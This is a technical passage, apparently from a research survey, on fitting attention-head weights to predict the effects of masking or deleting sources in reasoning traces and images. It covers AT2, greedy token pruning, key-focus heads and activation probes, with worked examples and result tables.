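Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call their version of this AT2. They divide the text a model has read or written into sources, such as sentences of its reasoning, and ask which sources influenced one sentence *Y* of its final response. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hide a random selection of the sources by blocking attention to them in every layer and head. Each source has a 50% chance of being in the selection. Record the probability that the model now gives to *Y*, and repeat this with 32 random selections.
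2. In the undisturbed run, measure how much attention *Y* pays to each source through each head.
3. Repeat both steps for 2,000 training examples, and fit one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicts the recorded probabilities.
4. Score the sources of any new text with the same coefficients, without hiding anything.

The score of a source *s* is:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h \, a^h_s, \qquad a^h_s = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y}\sum_{j \in s} a^h_{ij}$$

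Here $\theta_h$ is the coefficient of head *h*, and the first sum runs over all heads in all layers. The attention $a^h_s$ averages over the tokens of *Y* but sums over the tokens of the source, so longer source sentences tend to get more attention.

AT2 predicts the result of a run by adding up the scores of the sources that are still visible. The fit maximizes the correlation between these sums and the log-odds of *Y*, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. All coefficients start equal, so the fit begins at plain average attention and moves away from it only to increase the correlation.

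Suppose a model has two heads. Sentence A gets 0.3 of the first head's attention and 0.1 of the second's, while sentence B gets 0.1 and 0.5. With plain averaging, B scores higher, 0.3 to 0.2. If the fit gives the first head a coefficient of 0.9 and the second 0.1, A scores higher, 0.28 to 0.14.

Hiding many sources at once can reveal redundancy that hiding them one at a time misses. In the earlier example of a fact stated twice, the log-probability of the answer is -0.01 with both copies visible, -0.02 with one and -3 with neither. Hiding a single copy lowers the log-probability by only 0.01. When each copy is hidden half the time, hiding the first lowers it by 0.01 if the second is visible and by 2.98 if it isn't, or about 1.5 on average. A linear model fitted to these log-probabilities would give both copies a high score. But a trace with half its sentences hidden is an even stranger input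 than a trace with one hidden.

#### Two tests of a score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to evaluate scores. One is the top-*k* drop, the fall in the log-probability of *Y* after hiding the *k* highest-scoring sources. Suppose *Y* has a probability of 0.9 with everything visible, 0.3 with sentence A hidden and 0.8 with sentence B hidden. A method that ranks A first has a top-1 drop of ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 = 1.10, and a method that ranks B first has a drop of 0.12. The larger drop means that the first method has found the more influential sentence.

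The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of scores. The researchers hide random selections of sources, predict each result by summing the scores of the visible sources, and take the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. Suppose a method gives sentences A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and 0:

| Visible sentences | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual probability of *Y* |
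|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.9 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 |

The two orders differ only in the top two rows, so the LDS is 0.8. An LDS compares runs of the model rather than sentences, so it isn't comparable to the correlations of about 0.2 in *Thought Anchors*.

#### Results on reasoning traces

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested reasoning with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two datasets. One contains questions that require some arithmetic or counting based on a passage, and the other contains opinion questions about global issues. For each sentence of the final response, they scored the sentences of the reasoning and of any passage in the prompt.

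AT2 did better than plain average attention and a gradient score on both tests. It performed about as well as direct ablation, which requires fitting a new linear model to each example using dozens or hundreds of runs with hidden sources. Coefficients trained on a general set of law, logic and mathematics problems worked about as well as those trained on the same kind of question as the test. The coefficients were trained with single tokens as sources but also worked for sentences.

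Once AT2 was fitted, computing its scores for Llama-3.1-8B took less than half as long as one pass over the text, even when the software hadn't saved the attention weights. Fitting it requires 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 passes. Suppressing each sentence in turn in an average 144-sentence trace takes 144 passes, so AT2 would start to save computation after about 440 traces of similar length.

These results are good evidence that a weighted combination of heads can predict masking effects where a plain average can't, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning. A final response often repeats the wording of the reasoning before it. In one example, the response justifies religious freedom with "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability", a list that appears word for word in the reasoning. AT2 and direct ablation both score those words highly. The scores correctly identify where the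 wording came from, but they may not explain how the model arrived at its opinion. AT2 also measures effects only on the response, so it doesn't test how one reasoning sentence affects another.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two further limits. Adding up scores ignores interactions between sources, and attention affects the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model chooses. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text that supports each, so some of that attention has nothing to do with why it wrote "cat".

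### Greedy deletion of reasoning tokens

Singh and Hakkani-Tür fitted attention to the effects of deleting tokens rather than masking sentences. Their method, greedy pruning, tries deleting each token of a reasoning chain in turn. It permanently removes the one whose deletion leaves the model's likelihood highest, then repeats the process with the remaining tokens. Tokens removed later rank as more important. Ranking a chain of 200 tokens takes 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 evaluations.

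Retesting matters because a token's importance changes as the tokens around it are removed. Rankings from the previous stage of pruning predicted the next deletions better than rankings from the full chain. This is another sign of redundancy, since a token can be dispensable only while some other token remains.

In 1,000 reasoning chains for GSM8K word problems, pronouns and other references were deleted first. Verbal descriptions of arithmetic, such as "twice" or "remaining", were also deleted early, while digits, symbols and equations were kept longest. *Thought Anchors* found that calculations had low counterfactual importance, but it used resampling, which lets a model redo a lost calculation. Deletion leaves the rest of the text without the number.

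The way the method measures likelihood also favors equations. Its main objective adds up the log-probabilities of the answer and of all the reasoning tokens that remain:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log P(R_K, A \mid Q)$$

Here *Q* is the question, *A* is the answer and $R_K$ is the remaining reasoning. Deleting a token removes its own log-probability from the sum. If the model gave a word a probability of 0.1, deleting it raises the sum by 2.3 nats. Even if the deletion lowers the log-probability of later tokens by 1 nat in all, the sum still rises by 1.3 nats, and the word looks safe to remove. Deleting a digit that the model was sure of brings no such gain. The ranking therefore reflects both a token's influence and how predictable it was. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also tried an objective that counts only the answer, which doesn't have this problem. Equations again outlasted the other categories, but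 by a smaller margin.

#### Predicting the deletions from attention

To test whether attention contains the same information, the researchers measured the average attention each token receives from later tokens in each head. They trained a small two-layer neural network to predict from these averages the likelihood after the token is deleted, which determines the ranking. They trained the network on 200 GSM8K examples with Llama-3.1-8B, and its predictions on 1,000 new examples had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the true values.

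The 0.88 correlation is far higher than any in *Thought Anchors*, but the two aren't comparable because this predictor had examples to learn from and its target was a likelihood computed over fixed text. The paper reporting 0.88 also doesn't specify whether it is an average over separate chains or a correlation over all tokens pooled together. Long chains have lower total likelihoods than short ones, so pooling could produce a high correlation even if the predictor ranked the tokens within each chain poorly. The chains came from ordinary instruction-tuned models solving easy problems, not from models trained for long reasoning.

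Unfitted attention scores did much worse at a related task, pruning reasoning chains. Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained weaker student models on pruned chains, reasoning that a good pruning method should keep the text a student needs to learn from. One method, adapted from H2O, deleted the tokens with the least accumulated attention over all heads. On GSM8K, students trained on these chains were less accurate than those trained on greedily pruned chains at every length tested.

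The fit may not fully explain the difference, because H2O's rule has other disadvantages here. It favors early tokens, and it was designed to discard cached tokens whose information may survive elsewhere, not to cut words out of a text. Singh and Hakkani-Tür did not run a direct test, which would prune chains with the fitted predictor and train students on them.

### Predicting which parts of an image matter

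The clearest numbers come from models that reason about images. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, apply nearly the same method as AT2 to such models. Their sources are regions of the image, and their targets are steps of the reasoning. They hide random sets of regions, record how the probability of a step changes, and fit one weight per head. These are the average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on five kinds of task:

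| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Plain average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the pixels | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance traced back through the layers | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Fitted attention | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Fitting raised attention from near the bottom of the table to the top with almost no loss of speed. The other three models showed the same pattern, with an average LDS of 0.70 for fitted attention and 0.40 or 0.41 for the plain average.

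Even random scores have an LDS of 0.31, probably because hiding more of the image usually lowers the probability of the text. If the random scores are all positive, their sum over the visible regions also falls as more regions are hidden, so it partly tracks that probability without identifying any important region. Plain attention is only 0.09 above this baseline, while fitted attention is 0.41 above it.

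Kang and colleagues also tried a more flexible predictor, a neural network with 256 times as many parameters. It explained 67% of the variance in the masking effects, against 65% for the linear weights, so simple weighting seems to capture most of what attention can predict about these effects. The remaining third may reflect factors that attention weights leave out, such as the content of the value vectors. But the result may not carry over to reasoning sentences, because image regions don't restate one another or build on earlier regions as sentences do.

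### Selecting heads by labels

A cruder way to calibrate attention is to use only the heads that do well on labeled examples. Nie and colleagues kept the heads that best separated essential from redundant steps, which they call "key-focus heads". The labels came from other language models, not from an intervention.

They then ran a small causal test on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. They took traces that had ended in a correct answer, used the best head to score the steps, and deleted either the top or the bottom 30% before asking the model for a final solution. Deleting the high-scoring steps reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, while deleting the low-scoring steps had little effect. This supports the head's ranking on problems much harder than those used to select it. However, steps that state the answer probably score highly, and deleting them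 would lower the solve rate even if the head had ranked the other steps badly.

Nie and colleagues used the key-focus heads to train models to reason more briefly. They reduced the reward for steps that received little attention and the penalty for steps that received a lot. A 1.5-billion-parameter model became 7.3 percentage points more accurate on six mathematics benchmarks while producing about 60% less text. Most of that improvement did not depend on attention. Training with the same length-based reward but no attention scores gave 62.2% accuracy with 4,046 tokens per answer, compared with 61.8% and 3,114 tokens when attention guided the training. The attention scores helped cut another 23% of the text at almost the same accuracy, which suggests that many of the steps that received little attention were dispensable.

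### Probes on activations

Besides attention weights, a model's internal signals include its activations, or internal vectors. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* describes probes, small classifiers that predict a step's importance from these activations. The researchers first reduced each trace to a core of steps that still led to the right answer in at least four of five attempts and to which the model still assigned a reasonably high probability as text. They labeled the steps in this core important and those discarded in an initial screening removable, and left out steps discarded later.

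In five reasoning models, the probes classified 80% to 84% of steps correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model that read the text of the whole trace, got at most about 60%. When the reasoning models processed a step without the text before it, the probes' accuracy fell to between 57% and 76%.

The probes had an advantage over Gemini because they were trained on labeled steps, while Gemini was given only a written definition. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained ModernBERT, a text model, on the same labels, and it also performed worse than the probes. In a separate test, the researchers used Gemini's ranking to decide which steps to try removing first. For every model on both datasets, the resulting cores were larger than those from a random order. Even a careful reader of a trace may therefore be a poor judge of which steps the model can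 do without.

The original labels relied partly on gradients computed inside the model, which created a risk of circularity. The researchers repeated the training with labels from the random order of removal, and the probes still reached 75% to 83% accuracy. Accuracy would probably be lower on the steps in between, which are the hardest to classify.

The probes can score a step as soon as the model has written it, which is an advantage over the receiver-head score. They use only the step and the text before it, whereas the receiver-head score depends on attention from later sentences. The study did not compare the probes with attention scores, so it doesn't establish which signal is more accurate.

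### Transfer across tasks and models

Calibration saves computation only if the fitted weights work on texts outside the training set. The evidence on new tasks is fairly encouraging. AT2's general coefficients did about as well as its task-specific ones. Kang and colleagues found a larger drop. Their weights for Qwen3-VL had an LDS of 0.70 to 0.74 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others, still well above plain attention. Training on a mixture of tasks removed the drop. Weights trained only on natural images had an LDS of 0.67 on medical scans.

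Transfer from correct to incorrect reasoning looks less reliable. Kang and colleagues trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly. Their predictions became less accurate about 20% of the way through traces that led to wrong answers. Researchers looking for the source of an error need the scores to work in those traces, so a training set should include failures.

The coefficients for attention heads don't transfer between models, because head 4 of layer 19 in one model has no counterpart in another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the large coefficients mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread through all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both groups fit each model separately. Coefficients may hold up better when the same model is trained further. When Nie and colleagues trained models to write shorter reasoning, each head's accuracy at separating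 essential from redundant steps stayed similar, with correlations above 0.85 between checkpoints.

One model's activations can be used to predict which steps matter in another model's reasoning, even though the weights don't transfer between models. In the probe study, one model read another's traces, and a new probe on its activations predicted the importance labels as accurately as a probe on the activations of the model that wrote the traces. A researcher could therefore use a calibrated open model to score traces from a model whose internals are inaccessible, at least if the calibration includes traces from the inaccessible model.

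### What the fit was trained to predict

A successful fit shows that attention contains information about the effects of the intervention used in training. AT2 and the method of Kang and colleagues predict the effects of masking, and Singh and Hakkani-Tür's network predicts the effects of deletion. In all three cases, the rest of the text stays as written, so the predicted effects are closer to direct than to total effects.

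This limits how much fitting attention scores to suppression effects could improve their agreement with resampling. An attention score that predicted suppression effects perfectly would correlate with resampling only as well as suppression itself does. That correlation was 0.20 for pairs of sentences, about the same as the unfitted receiver-head score's 0.22. It might be higher for whole sentences, but a score that predicts suppression better won't necessarily predict better which sentences change the answer.

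A large coefficient also doesn't prove that its head carries the influence. If recent sentences had the largest effects, a head that always attends to the most recent text would be a useful predictor, even if removing it changed nothing. A model fitted only to position, length and sentence type would show how much of the accuracy comes from such regularities, but neither Cohen-Wang and colleagues nor Singh and Hakkani-Tür report this baseline. In a similar check, the probe study found that a model given all the surface features together, including position and length, was much worse than the activation probe at telling important steps from removable ones.

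### Fitting attention to resampling

None of these studies fits attention to resampling results, which would be the direct way to predict total effects on the answer. One obstacle is the compute required. Resampling 2,000 traces of average length with 100 rollouts per sentence would take about 60 billion tokens, over 200 times as many as AT2 would process in its 64,000 passes on traces of that length. The 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* contain only about 2,900 sentences, too few to fit 1,920 head coefficients reliably.

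A smaller experiment might be enough, because a fit over many sentences averages out noise that would make individual scores unusable. With ten rollouts per sentence, 200 traces would take about 600 million tokens and provide 28,800 sentences. With so few rollouts, the target should be a signed change, such as the advantage that Du and colleagues use, because noise pushes KL scores upward.

A resampling score describes what tends to happen after a sentence across many possible continuations, but attention measured on the recorded text describes only one of them. A plan that isn't used in that continuation might still matter in most of the others. Averaging attention over the rollouts that keep the sentence would match the resampling score better, but scoring a new trace would then require new rollouts, which calibration is supposed to avoid. Activations at the sentence itself don't depend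 on what comes next, so a probe trained on them to predict resampling scores could avoid the problem.
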